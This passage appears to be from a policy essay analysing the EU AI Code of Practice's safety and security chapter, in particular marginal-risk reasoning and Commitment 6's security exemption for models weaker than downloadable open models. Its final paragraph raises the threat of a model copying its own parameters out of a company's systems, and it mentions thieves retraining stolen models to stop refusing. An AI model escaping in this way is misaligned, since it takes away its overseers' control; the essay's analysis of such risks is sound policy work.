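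Other parts of the chapter mostly favour the natural reading. For the four specified risks, companies must define tiers based on capabilities, and a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon has that capability even if other models do too. The Code also lists the number of users and interactions with other AI models as sources of risk. On that view, another dangerous model can make the company's model more dangerous, and a model equivalent to existing ones still adds risk if it has millions of new users.

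The best textual argument for marginal risk comes from the definitions of the specified risks, which include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to carry out attacks. If a free model has already lowered those barriers, a second model may not lower them much further. Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could make a marginal-risk argument in its Model Report. But it would have to justify the argument to the AI Office, including why the existing level of risk was acceptable.

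Commitment 6, on security, is more explicit. It exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, so the company has no duty under this commitment to protect the model's parameters from theft. Williams and colleagues think this seems to permit comparison with open models for security risks, but that it is less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks. The commitment on safety measures, such as refusal training and filters, has no such exemption, which suggests that the drafters didn't intend one, since they wrote one for security.

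The exemption makes sense because the first three premises of the justification usually hold for theft. Anyone can get the open model, it will stay available, and a thief has little reason to steal a weaker one. The exemption doesn't require the fourth premise, that the open model's own risk is acceptable. But if the open model is dangerous, guarding a weaker one does little to protect the public from misuse.

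The wording still doesn't specify whether the model must be weaker in every respect or only overall. A company's model might be worse than GLM-5.2 at programming but much better at virology, and a thief interested in biological weapons would have good reason to steal it. To be safe, a company should claim the exemption only if its model is weaker in every capability relevant to a systemic risk. It should compare the models with refusals removed from both, because a thief could retrain the stolen one to stop refusing.

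The exemption also ignores propensities. Commitment 6 covers models that copy their own parameters out of the company's systems, as well as theft by people. A model could be less capable than the best open model but more inclined to escape, and the open model's availability wouldn't make that escape any less harmful. As developers release stronger open-weight models, more closed models will qualify for the exemption, including some capable enough for their propensities to matter.
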